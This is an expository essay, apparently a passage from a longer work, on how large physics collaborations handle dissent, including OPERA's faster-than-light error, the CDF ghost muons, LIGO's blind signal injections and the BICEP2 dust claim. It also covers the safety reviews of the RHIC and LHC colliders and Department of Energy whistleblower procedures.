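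The wider review can catch problems that specialists miss. Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment's 1000th paper* follows a team that found collisions producing three heavy particles at once. The team had already satisfied its review committee when comments from physicists in other specialties showed that readers could misinterpret the result in a way the team had not considered. The team rewrote the paper to prevent this.

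Members have a personal reason to object to a bad paper, because their names will be on it. The CMS constitution (2015) gives authorship to physicists who have been members for at least a year and whose institutes have done their share of the work. Anyone may decline to sign a particular paper by telling the chair of the authorship committee. But the collaboration must approve anything that uses its raw data or software before it is shared outside CMS, and a smaller group of members may publish only from information CMS has already released. A physicist who thinks a CMS paper is wrong can therefore remove their name, but can't publish a rival analysis of the same unreleased data.

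### Blind analysis

Physicists who expect a measurement to come out at 10 will look for a mistake if they get 12. If they get 10, they may stop looking, even if two mistakes have cancelled out. Blind analysis prevents this by fixing the method before anyone can see the result. Sometimes a computer adds a secret number to the answer and removes it only at the end. In searches for new particles, physicists often hide the part of the data where the particle would appear and test their method on the rest. One team described in Symmetry could not look at the hidden data until its reviewers agreed, and saw its signal a few hours after they did.

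Blinding also makes disagreement easier. While the result is hidden, nobody knows whether an objection to the method will support or undermine a discovery, so colleagues have less reason to resent the person who raises it. But blinding protects only against bias in analysts' choices, so it won't correct errors in the equipment, such as a faulty clock.

### LIGO's false signal

LIGO looks for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space, with two detectors, one in Washington State and one in Louisiana. In 2009 LIGO and its European partner, Virgo, agreed to let about five members secretly insert false signals. In Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, LIGO physicists Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein explain that the collaboration wanted to settle its standards of evidence during a drill because a possible discovery excites people and puts reputations at stake.

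On 16 September 2010 the LIGO and Virgo detectors recorded a strong signal that looked like two black holes merging. Members knew it might be false but treated it as real for six months. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, members calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They also wrote a discovery paper, and a separate detection committee checked the work.

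Some members wanted to claim a "detection", others only "evidence", and a third group wanted to wait for more signals. They compromised on a title that began "Evidence for the Direct Detection". In March 2011 the members voted unanimously that the case was good enough to announce. The laboratory's director then opened an envelope and told them that the signal was false.

The drill also exposed a mistake by the insertion team, which had used old software with two bugs, one of which made the signal seem to come from the wrong part of the sky. Members found the bugs within hours of the envelope being opened, but for the six months before that, the secrecy needed for the test had kept hundreds of qualified people from checking the software.

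An earlier test ended differently. In *Gravity's Ghost*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2011) describes watching physicists argue for 18 months about a small jump that both LIGO detectors recorded in September 2007. They decided not to claim a discovery, and the jump turned out to be another inserted signal. It was much weaker than the 2010 signal, so their caution was reasonable, but the case shows that a sceptical group can also reject the kind of signal it was set up to detect.

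In September 2015, when LIGO recorded its first real gravitational wave, members reused the checklist from the 2010 drill. Some still argued for waiting to see a second merger before announcing anything. Another probable signal arrived within a month and persuaded nearly everyone, so LIGO never had to decide how long a few holdouts could delay a discovery.

### Faster than light

In September 2011, OPERA, a physics experiment with about 170 members, had to decide how to treat members who disagreed. The experiment sent neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, 730 kilometres from CERN to an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy. They seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have, which would contradict Einstein's special theory of relativity.

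Physics World's *'Tension' emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011) gives the uncertainty as 6.9 nanoseconds from chance variation and 7.4 from possible flaws in the equipment and method. Combined in the usual way, these make

√(6.9² + 7.4²) ≈ 10.1 nanoseconds.

The result was therefore six times its uncertainty, which normally means chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the 7.4 accounted only for flaws the physicists had thought of.

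After heated discussions, OPERA's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, called a vote. A majority supported posting the paper online and presenting it at seminars, and submitting it to a journal later. About ten senior members declined to sign.

Ereditato argued that OPERA had done all the checks it could and that nobody outside had found an error. CERN Bulletin's *Touching base with OPERA* (2011) describes the strategy as handing the result to the scientific community, though other groups would need several months to make their own measurements. The dissenters wanted to spend those months on more checks first. One check was to time the arrivals using a different kind of signal from the detector, which required remeasuring some cables. Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group and did not sign, told Physics World, "There are so many things that people outside can't check."

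One member estimated that by October up to half the collaboration opposed sending the paper to a journal immediately. Before submitting it, OPERA repeated the measurement with much shorter bursts of neutrinos. This answered another of the dissenters' objections, that nobody could tell exactly when each neutrino had left CERN. The New York Times' *Neutrino Finding Is Repeated in Second Experiment, Opera Scientists Say* reports that the neutrinos again arrived early, by about 62 nanoseconds. The repeat used the same clock and cables, so it could not reveal a fault in either.

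Accounts differ on how many members still objected. Ereditato told the Times that everyone had signed the new version, but a news report quoted in Behind the Black's *Faster than light* counted 180 signers and about 15 dissenters. According to that report, about four of the original dissenters had signed and four other people had withdrawn.

The fault was in the timing system. Reich (2012) reports in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* that tests in December 2011 found a badly connected optical fibre between a GPS receiver on the surface and the master clock underground. The time signal was reaching the clock 73 nanoseconds late, so neutrinos seemed to arrive early by the same amount. The master clock also ran slightly fast, which cancelled part of the error and left about 60 nanoseconds. The error from the loose fibre alone was about ten times the whole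 allowance for flaws in the equipment and method. OPERA's blind analysis could not expose the error because everyone had relied on the same wrong delay.

Two neighbouring experiments at Gran Sasso, ICARUS and LVD, supplied independent evidence. ICARUS timed neutrinos from the same beam with its own detector and found in March 2012 that they did not travel faster than light. LVD had recorded some of the same cosmic-ray particles as OPERA, and comparing the two sets of times showed that OPERA's were off by about 73 nanoseconds from 2008 until the end of 2011.

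Both sides in the publication dispute were partly right. Outsiders showed that the result was wrong, as Ereditato had hoped, but only people with access to OPERA's equipment could find the loose fibre, as Hagner had warned. We can't tell whether OPERA would have found it so quickly without worldwide attention. The physicist Matthew Strassler, quoted by Reich, praised the detective work but asked why OPERA had not done those checks before announcing the result.

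The leaders fared worse than the dissenters. In late March 2012, representatives of OPERA's member institutions voted on motions of no confidence in Ereditato and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero. Gizmodo's *Two Leaders of Faster Than Light Neutrino Team Resign* relays a count of 16 out of 29 against them, or about 55%, which matches the figure that Luca Stanco, a group leader who had declined to sign, gave in Commissariat, *Spokesperson for the OPERA collaboration resigns*. The vote fell short of the two thirds needed to remove them, but both resigned. Ereditato still defended releasing an "uncomfortable" result so that others could examine it.

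Staff at national laboratories have no similar vote on whether their director should stay. At Livermore, for example, Roy Woodruff could complain about the director, but he and his colleagues could not vote him out.

### The ghost muons

A much larger share of members refused to sign a 2008 paper from CDF, a collaboration of about 600 physicists who studied collisions at Fermilab's Tevatron, then the world's most powerful collider. A team led by Paolo Giromini was studying muons, heavier relatives of the electron, and found tens of thousands of collisions with more muons than expected. Many of these muons seemed to start outside the beam pipe, farther out than known particles should usually travel before producing muons. Giromini's team called these collisions "ghosts".

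Physics World's *Fermilab 'ghosts' hint at new particles* (2008) reports that almost a third of CDF's members, including some entire university groups, left their names off the paper. Many thought it was premature. The Oxford group, for example, wanted CDF to finish studying ordinary explanations first. Mark Lancaster of University College London withdrew his name too, though he called the reported effect "very interesting" and said the point of the paper was to let others check it.

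CDF's reviewers had already required the team to remove some of its speculation about causes from the paper. The final version, *Study of multi-muon events produced in pp̄ interactions at √s=1.96 TeV*, claimed no discovery and said in its abstract only that CDF was "presently unable to fully account for" the events. But the collaboration did not prevent members who believed the speculation from publishing it under their own names. Within days Giromini and six colleagues posted a separate paper that proposed three new particles.

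D0, the other large experiment at the Tevatron, then looked for the same effect. *Search for Excess Dimuon Production in the Radial Region* (2009) estimated that 0.40% of D0's two-muon events had a muon that started between 1.6 and about 10 centimetres from the collision point. The uncertainties were larger than the estimate, so D0 found no significant excess. CDF later studied a larger sample, as Science 2.0's *Multimuons CDF Mystery Continues* describes, and found that the two main muons in ghost events flew apart in nearly opposite directions. *Comment on the Updated CDF "Ghost" Events* (2012) showed that decays of relatively light new particles would spread the muons over a much wider range of angles.

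Nobody confirmed the signal. Tommaso Dorigo, a CDF physicist, writes in Science 2.0's *The Multimuon Analysis* that physicists eventually attributed it to the collaboration's inability to fully understand its muon detectors. The sceptics seem to have been right about the physics, but publication did little harm, since the paper was cautious and gave D0 a result to test.

The number of members who decline to sign a paper is a poor guide to how wrong it is. About 6% of OPERA's members withheld their names from a claim that proved completely wrong, while nearly a third of CDF's refused to sign a paper that mostly described an unexplained result. The number may depend more on how comfortable people feel refusing. Physics World called the number of CDF withdrawals highly unusual, but Jacobo Konigsberg, one of CDF's leaders, said it was "expected" that some people would feel uncomfortable signing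 such a paper.

### Two detectors on one collider

D0 could check CDF because Fermilab had built two large detectors on the Tevatron. CERN did the same with the Large Hadron Collider, since no other laboratory has a machine that could repeat its results. Physicists can search for almost any new particle with either the ATLAS or the CMS detector, but the two use different magnets and different materials to measure the particles from a collision. Separate collaborations built them and analyse their data, so a hardware fault or programming error in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

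In July 2012 the ATLAS and CMS experiments both reported a new particle, the Higgs boson, at about the same mass. Each had strong evidence by itself, and together they left little doubt. But two experiments can agree by chance. In December 2015 both saw a few more pairs of photons than expected at an energy of about 750 billion electronvolts. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about a possible new particle before larger samples in 2016 showed that both surpluses were due to chance.

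ATLAS and CMS use the same beams and often the same software to simulate collisions, and they compare their results with predictions from the same theorists. Many of their members trained in the same departments and depend on the same national funding agencies. An error in a shared simulation could mislead both, so a second detector protects best against mistakes in the first detector and in the work of the people who run it.

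### Dust in the BICEP2 data

Sometimes a competitor has the missing evidence. In March 2014 the team running BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had found traces of gravitational waves from the first instant of the universe. It had measured a faint swirling pattern in the polarization of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

Dust in our own galaxy can produce a similar pattern. Astronomers can tell the two apart by observing at several frequencies, because dust is much brighter at higher ones. BICEP2 had observed at only one. The European Planck satellite had measured the dust at higher frequencies, but its team had not yet released the data for that part of the sky. The BICEP2 team based one of its dust estimates on an image from a slide that a Planck scientist had shown at a conference.

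Within two months, outside physicists, including Raphael Flauger, Colin Hill and David Spergel, had reanalysed the available information and argued that dust might explain the whole signal. The BICEP2 team dropped the estimate based on the slide and expressed more doubt when it published the paper in June. In September, Planck reported that dust could produce a signal about as strong as the one BICEP2 had detected. The two teams then combined their data and announced in early 2015 that they had found no significant evidence of the gravitational waves.

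More open discussion inside BICEP2 might have led to a more cautious announcement, but it could not have settled the question, because Planck had the necessary measurements. Outsiders corrected the claim quickly because other telescopes could observe the sky, whereas only OPERA's members could inspect the fibre at issue in their experiment.

### Does internal review absorb dissent or hide it?

Sociologists who have spent years among physicists disagree about how much collaborations value critics. LIGO's members impressed Collins with how relentlessly they questioned their own work, and he ended his book by recommending them as a model for other sciences. According to American Scientist, the historian Peter Galison has pointed out that a majority vote can't decide what is true, but a collaboration that waits for everyone to agree may let a few cautious members delay a result forever.

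In her 1995 article *How Superorganisms Change*, Karin Knorr-Cetina compared particle physics collaborations to insect colonies because their members act so much like parts of a whole. She argued that collaborations settle many of their most important disagreements at the start, when groups choose their partners and decide what detector to build. A member who objects to the design ten years later does so after the detector has been built. She also described practices that play down individuals and "paper over their conflicts and competition", such as having each speaker present the work of the whole collaboration.

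She did not think members were trapped, because physicists can leave for other kinds of work, while honeybees can't survive alone. Members also relied on trust in many matters that managers and formal rules govern elsewhere. Trust makes cooperation easier, but it can also stop people from checking each other's work, as it did when Victor Ninov's colleagues accepted his evidence for element 118.

Much of this debate stays private. In *Recognition of individuals in large collaborations*, CMS's leaders said the consensus at the time was against publishing internal notes, which record analyses in more detail than papers do. They noted that publication would give outsiders details they might never otherwise see, and might encourage people to write better notes. But competitors could use the ideas, and "our mistakes would be out in the open".

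Privacy benefits dissenters. People may criticize a draft more frankly if journalists can't read their comments, and junior physicists can make mistakes without the whole field knowing. But readers of a finished paper see only what survived the review. If someone has withdrawn their name, readers would have to notice that it was missing from a list of thousands, and they still wouldn't know why. The public learned about the disputes in OPERA and CDF mainly because members talked to reporters.

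Review also takes time, which hurts junior members more than professors. ATLAS's *Joint ECFA-ApPEC-NuPECC Working Group Recognition of Individuals* (2020) says that approving and writing a paper can be "a long and sometimes painful process" that outlasts a student's or postdoctoral researcher's time on the experiment. A team that proposes an unusual method may wait longer, and ATLAS admits that this may discourage innovation. A young physicist with a year left on a contract therefore has reason to use the standard method, even if they suspect something is wrong with it.

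To reduce the damage, ATLAS lets students put their own unpublished results in their theses, releases some results before the full paper is ready, and keeps members on the author list for a year after they leave. Young physicists still need recommendations from senior colleagues, and nominations from project leaders and institute representatives help decide who speaks for ATLAS at conferences. At CMS, a team leader can also keep a newly qualified member off the author list, according to the collaboration's *Authorship* page.

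Hagner and Stanco, the critics Physics World named in the OPERA dispute, both led groups. Junior members could also refuse to sign, but we know much less about how often they do or how it affects them. Reporters tend to interview group leaders, and a student who doubted an analysis but kept quiet would appear in the author list like everyone else.

Releasing the data would let outsiders check a result without exposing anyone's private comments. CMS began publishing some of its collision data in 2014, and in 2020 the main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider agreed to start releasing data for research about five years after collecting it. Outside physicists have used the CMS data for their own studies. But because of the delay, a student who doubted a paper may have left physics before outsiders can check it.

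## Who decided that particle colliders were safe?

The mistakes in OPERA and CDF embarrassed physicists but endangered nobody. Some people have feared that a collider could create an object that destroys the Earth, which would leave nobody to correct the error. Physicists have reviewed this danger for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. They concluded each time that the machine was safe, and that consensus has held. The critics' better arguments were about how the reviewers presented the risk and what the reviewers stood to lose if a collider did not run.

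### What people feared

Strange matter drew the most attention at first. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third, the strange quark, and some theorists think it could be more stable than ordinary nuclei, though nobody has found any. A collision might make a small lump of it, called a strangelet, which would convert the nuclei it touched into more strange matter until the Earth had become a dense ball about 100 metres across.

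In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues list four conditions for such a disaster, all of which they considered unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the stable lumps would need a negative charge, and a collider would have to be able to make them. The charge matters because nuclei are positive and would repel a positive lump.

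A second fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The third was a microscopic black hole. Some theories with extra dimensions of space predict that the LHC could make one. Most physicists expect such black holes to evaporate instantly, but a stable one might settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it.

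### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists' main evidence against all three comes from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei. Cosmic rays have collided with each other, and with moons and stars, for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider can reach. If such collisions caused disasters, astronomers should see the results.

The argument works best for vacuum decay, because a change that began almost anywhere would have reached us by now. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC's designers planned about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years. Dividing the second number by the first puts the risk at no more than 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

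The comparison is less direct for strangelets and black holes. A cosmic ray usually hits a stationary target, so whatever the collision makes keeps moving at great speed and might break up or pass straight through the Moon. Collider beams meet head-on, so what they make can be almost at rest. A dangerous object made in a collider might therefore stay in the Earth, even if similar objects made by cosmic rays had always escaped.

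### Brookhaven's review

In 1999, as Brookhaven prepared to collide gold nuclei in RHIC, a reader named Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* to ask about black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in the magazine that RHIC could not make them. He then raised strangelets himself as a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", but called a disaster "not plausible". Journalists soon took an interest.

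Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review the danger: Wilczek, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT. In early August, Jaffe told MIT's student newspaper that the director could not ignore even an "absurd" safety question without harming the laboratory's reputation. On 28 September the panel reported that established physics firmly excluded all three disasters and that it saw no reason to delay RHIC.

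Three theorists at CERN, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, studied strangelets separately. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* they concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt", but conceded that someone could always invent a special hypothesis to get around their argument.

The two groups found gaps in each other's evidence. Busza's panel had relied on the Moon, which has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei. Dar's group pointed out that this proves nothing if strangelets come only from gold nuclei and are always made at rest. They relied instead on collisions in open space, where a slow strangelet would eventually drift into a star and make it explode. Busza's panel replied that a strangelet might decay before it reached a star but still last long enough to do harm on Earth. Neither group thought these possibilities likely,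 and both believed theory gave further reasons for confidence. The Harvard physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson wrote in *Nature* that the worry was "a fair concern" and that the two papers had answered it.

### How small a risk is small enough?

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, accepted that the true risk was zero if current theory was right, but he objected to the claim that the cosmic-ray evidence was reassuring enough by itself. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) starts with the difference between an estimate of a risk and an upper bound on it. An upper bound of 1 in 10,000 means that the evidence rules out any larger risk, so the real risk could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 10,000.

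On its more pessimistic assumptions, the Brookhaven panel's original figures gave a bound of about 1 in 10,000 for destroying the Earth. The panel had said that this case left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suggests how four capable physicists could have made this mistake:

1. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon by now. The chance of the Moon surviving that would be practically zero.
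2. If RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, cosmic rays would have made only about one.
3. When the expected number is one, the chance of getting none is e⁻¹, or about 37%.

The Moon's survival therefore rules out a large risk but says little about a risk of 1 in 10,000.

Dar's group had a much lower bound, 2 in 100 million over ten years, but also misdescribed it. They wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound amounts to 2 in a billion a year, and if the risk were that high, the chance of a disaster within 500 million years would be about 63%.

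Kent then multiplied each bound by the world's population, which was about 6 billion. The CERN group's bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven panel's allowed up to 60,000, even after a refined calculation lowered it to 1 in 100,000. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called this multiplication "absurd", but insurers and safety regulators make much the same calculation.

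For comparison, Kent used British rules for nuclear waste, which told operators to keep reducing the risk of an accident until it was below one in a million a year. Such an accident might kill about five people. A limit of equal strictness for killing everyone would be

(10⁻⁶ × 5) ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

Counting the loss of future generations would make the limit about ten million times stricter. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a looser standard, that a collider is acceptable if it is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. That would allow a risk of about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that facing a natural risk does not entitle anyone to add an avoidable one. He agreed that the benefits of research might justify some risk, but pointed out that nobody had made that case for RHIC.

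In response to Kent's criticism, the panel removed the word "comfortable", said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, and thanked him in the revised paper. But Kent understood that the government had based its authorization of RHIC partly on the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still sent readers to that version. The correction reached physicists more reliably than it reached the officials and journalists who had used the original.

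### CERN's reviews

By 2002 CERN's director-general had commissioned a study of the LHC. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law professor's long and critical history of the dispute, reports that CERN called the study's six authors independent, although one of them worked at CERN. The six concluded in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate through the radiation Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974.

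Nobody has observed Hawking radiation coming from a black hole. In 2004 William Unruh, a leading expert on the theory, and Ralf Schützhold wrote that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes emit it. Unruh later told the New York Times that the LHC's critics had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. CERN still needed a safety argument that would hold even if black holes did not evaporate.

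In 2007 its management set up a second group: John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev and Urs Wiedemann. Johnson counts all five as CERN theorists, though a later version of their report dropped Tkachev's CERN affiliation. Mangano worked out the new argument with Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, to whom CERN had already granted a visiting position. Their paper has several layers:

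1. Several different theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate.
2. A stable black hole with an electric charge would get stuck in the Earth when cosmic rays made it, and the Earth is still here. A dangerous one would have to be stable and also able to lose its charge, which is hard to reconcile with known physics.
3. A stable, neutral black hole might grow too slowly to be a problem. If space and time have seven dimensions in total, it would need at least six billion years to threaten the Earth. But with five dimensions it might need only 300,000.
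4. In the faster cases, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them. Astronomers see old stars of both kinds.

Johnson points out that the last step depends heavily on eight white dwarfs with suitable masses, ages and magnetic fields. The measurements for five of them came from a single 2007 paper, by astronomers who did not know that a safety case would depend on their work.

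CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the organization on research, checked Giddings and Mangano's paper and the group's report before CERN released them. Britain's Institute of Physics and the executive committee of the American Physical Society's particle physics division later endorsed the report, and *Physical Review D* published the paper. These checks involved experts from outside CERN, but most of them worked in the same field.

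The wording grew more confident at each stage. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis's group found "no basis for any concerns" and elsewhere wrote of "no conceivable danger". The policy committee said the work excluded "any possibility" of danger. It also cited the Sun as supporting evidence, although Giddings and Mangano had explained why ordinary stars could not settle the question. The differences between these phrases matter when the dispute is about very small probabilities, though many readers would treat the phrases as equivalent.

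### Plaga's objection

The most careful challenge to the black-hole argument came from Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who had become a German civil servant and wrote in a private capacity. *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga, 2008) uses a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which tiny black holes can last much longer than usually predicted. Plaga described one that would draw in matter soon after the LHC made it and give off harmful amounts of radiation. Johnson gives the power as 12 megatons of TNT a second, comparable to a large hydrogen bomb. Plaga argued that such black holes would leave white dwarfs intact, so the stars' survival could not rule them out. He also complained that Giddings and Mangano had excluded the smallest black holes without giving a reason. He suggested precautions such as raising the LHC's energy in steps, but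 did not ask CERN to abandon the collider.

Giddings and Mangano replied within three weeks in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). According to Johnson, they said that Plaga had applied a formula inconsistently and that his basic assumption was implausible, but they did not answer his point about the smallest black holes. Plaga denied the inconsistency. He also wrote that none of their technical conclusions was incorrect, and that the disagreement came only from different starting assumptions.

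That left the question of whether his assumptions were reasonable. In 2009 Casadio and Harms, who had devised the model, argued in a paper with Sergio Fabi that the LHC could not produce a catastrophic black hole. This is better evidence against Plaga's scenario than the short reply, because they knew the model best.

Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist, calculated that a black hole from the LHC might destroy the Earth in little more than five years. CERN arranged for Hermann Nicolai, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, to examine the calculation, but did not answer Rössler formally. Nicolai found the calculation invalid and inconsistent.

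Ellis told colleagues in August 2008 that the best answer to the critics was to switch the LHC on, since "within a few weeks" everyone would know that the safety group was right. This argument was weak, because a slowly growing black hole would go unnoticed for much longer than that. A faulty electrical connection then damaged the machine and delayed its first collisions by more than a year. The years of operation since then are evidence against the faster scenarios, but the case against the slower ones still depends on theory and observations of stars.

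### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Even a sound-looking calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very unlikely disasters, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the calculated risk. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The total risk is

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

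Suppose a review puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that the review has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the risk is one in ten thousand. Then

- a sound argument contributes about 1 in a billion, and
- a flawed argument contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million.

The total is about 101 in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A more precise calculation would barely change the total, but a second team could change it greatly by finding a flaw or ruling one out. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure an argument is sound, so the figure cannot be the total risk.

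A one in a thousand chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. They also count about 30 steps in Dar's strangelet argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. Kent's critique also wrongly gave the Brookhaven panel's weakest original bound as 1 in 5,000. Kent corrected the number in 2015, after Johnson could not reproduce it and asked about it.

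The risk of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. In the example above, if that risk were one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, the possibility of a flaw would add only one in a billion to the total risk and would no longer account for most of it. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows the right number. They show that if society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought CERN needed to justify such a figure before relying on its report alone.

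That seems too demanding in this case. A flaw in a safety argument is not itself a reason to expect danger, and a collider could produce a dangerous strangelet or black hole only if several unlikely things were all true. The flaws found so far support this view. For example, in 2005, when RHIC had been running for about five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they still estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

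One objection to Ord's method is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the risks cancel. They also think that several independent arguments can reduce the chance of error, and they praise Giddings and Mangano for offering more than one. But Kent warns that the astronomical arguments also rely on theory, so they are not fully independent of the theoretical ones and could share their mistakes.

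### No regulator and no ruling

No outside agency had to approve either collider's safety case. As Johnson explains in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the Department of Energy regulates its own research, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has almost no authority over it. CERN is an international organization with legal immunity in Switzerland and France.

Opponents therefore went to court. Wagner sued in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000 to stop RHIC. In 2008 he and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American involvement in the LHC until the government had assessed the collider's environmental effects. Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that the United States contributed too little to the project for federal environmental law to apply, but wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists".

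A Swiss court dismissed another case because of CERN's immunity. The European Court of Human Rights refused an urgent request in a short email that gave no reasons, and a German case was still on appeal in early 2009. None of these courts had examined the physics. Johnson thinks judges should examine it, and that those who cannot follow the equations can still look at who did the work, who paid for it and how often earlier assurances had changed. But a judge who relied on these clues might stop a safe experiment, because a biased reviewer can still be right.

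### Reviewers with a stake

Johnson looked hard for bias and pressure at CERN, but he names no physicist who was punished for calling a collider dangerous. He suggests that doubters might have feared for their careers, but his evidence of intimidation is thin. The best of it is that the physicist Francesco Calogero, who criticized the RHIC reviews in 2000, thanked colleagues without naming them because he did not want to associate them with his views. Johnson also cites a talk in which Ellis asked whether anyone believed that tiny black holes would be stable, and joked that he was holding a laser.

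Critics faced ridicule. Ellis called opponents of the LHC "nuts", and another well-known physicist used a cruder word. This might have discouraged young researchers from voicing doubts. But Kent criticized a CERN group's paper in detail, did part of that work with CERN's financial support, and thanked Ellis for suggesting relevant questions. Because the physical arguments for safety are strong, the absence of open dissent among particle physicists probably reflects agreement more than fear.

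The reviewers' lack of independence was a more serious weakness. Richard Posner, a federal judge, pointed out that every member of the Brookhaven panel either planned to work on RHIC or wanted its results for his own theories. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz worked at CERN, which was planning similar collisions. By 2008 CERN had little left besides the LHC, and Mangano believed that most member governments were waiting for a chance to close the laboratory. Calogero complained that many colleagues seemed to care more about public relations than complete objectivity. Even Rees, who had helped devise the cosmic-ray argument, wrote in 2003 that the RHIC theorists seemed to have aimed to reassure the public.

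Physicists sometimes point out that they would die in a catastrophe too. That makes deliberate recklessness very unlikely, but someone who has spent 20 years on a machine may accept a small risk that other people would not. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists use its facilities, so it is also hard to find experts who have no stake in them.

Kent and Calogero proposed solutions to this problem. Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk long before an experiment was ready, and wanted experts with no stake in the outcome to join the debate. Calogero proposed two teams, one to judge the danger objectively and the other to try to prove that the experiment was dangerous. Plaga did some of what the second team would have done, but he had no official role, and CERN did not have to answer him.

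## Do formal channels and legal protections work?

CERN could ignore Rainer Plaga because no procedure obliged it to answer an outside critic. Employees of American nuclear laboratories can use several formal procedures, most of them created after Roy Woodruff took his grievance to the university that employed him. Some provide for a review of the safety concern, while others provide compensation for retaliation without a ruling on whether the concern was right.

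| Channel | Who decides | What someone must show | What it can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department rule for contractor employees (Part 708) | An administrative judge in the department | The employee shows that speaking up contributed to the penalty; the employer must then prove it would have acted the same way anyway | Reinstatement, transfer preference, back pay, legal costs |
| Energy Reorganization Act | The Labor Department, or a federal court after a year's delay | The same | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal costs |
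| Contractor whistleblower law of 2013 | The energy secretary, after the inspector general investigates; a federal court if that fails | The same | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal costs |
| Employee concerns office | Staff of the department or the contractor | The employee only has to describe the concern | An investigation and repairs, but no compensation |
| Differing professional opinion | A senior manager, advised by a technical panel | The employee makes a technical case | A written answer, and perhaps a changed decision |
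| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The Board advises, and the energy secretary accepts or rejects the advice | The Board gathers its own evidence | A public recommendation, but nothing for the employee |

### Filing a complaint

Contractors employ most laboratory scientists, so Part 708 is the rule written for them. It protects people who tell their employer, the department, a member of Congress or another responsible official about a substantial danger, a serious violation of law, fraud or gross mismanagement. They must reasonably believe what they report, but they don't have to be right. The text in eCFR's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019) sets out the procedure:

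1. The employee files a signed complaint within 90 days of learning of the retaliation, usually with the manager of the department's local office. The clock stops for up to 150 days while the employee uses the employer's grievance procedure. The employer receives a copy of the complaint with the employee's name on it.
2. The local manager either dismisses the complaint or sends it to the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals, which normally has 60 days to investigate.
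3. An administrative judge from that office holds a hearing. The employee must show that speaking up more likely than not contributed to the penalty. The contractor then needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway.
4. Either side can appeal to the office's director and then to the energy secretary, who steps in only in extraordinary circumstances.

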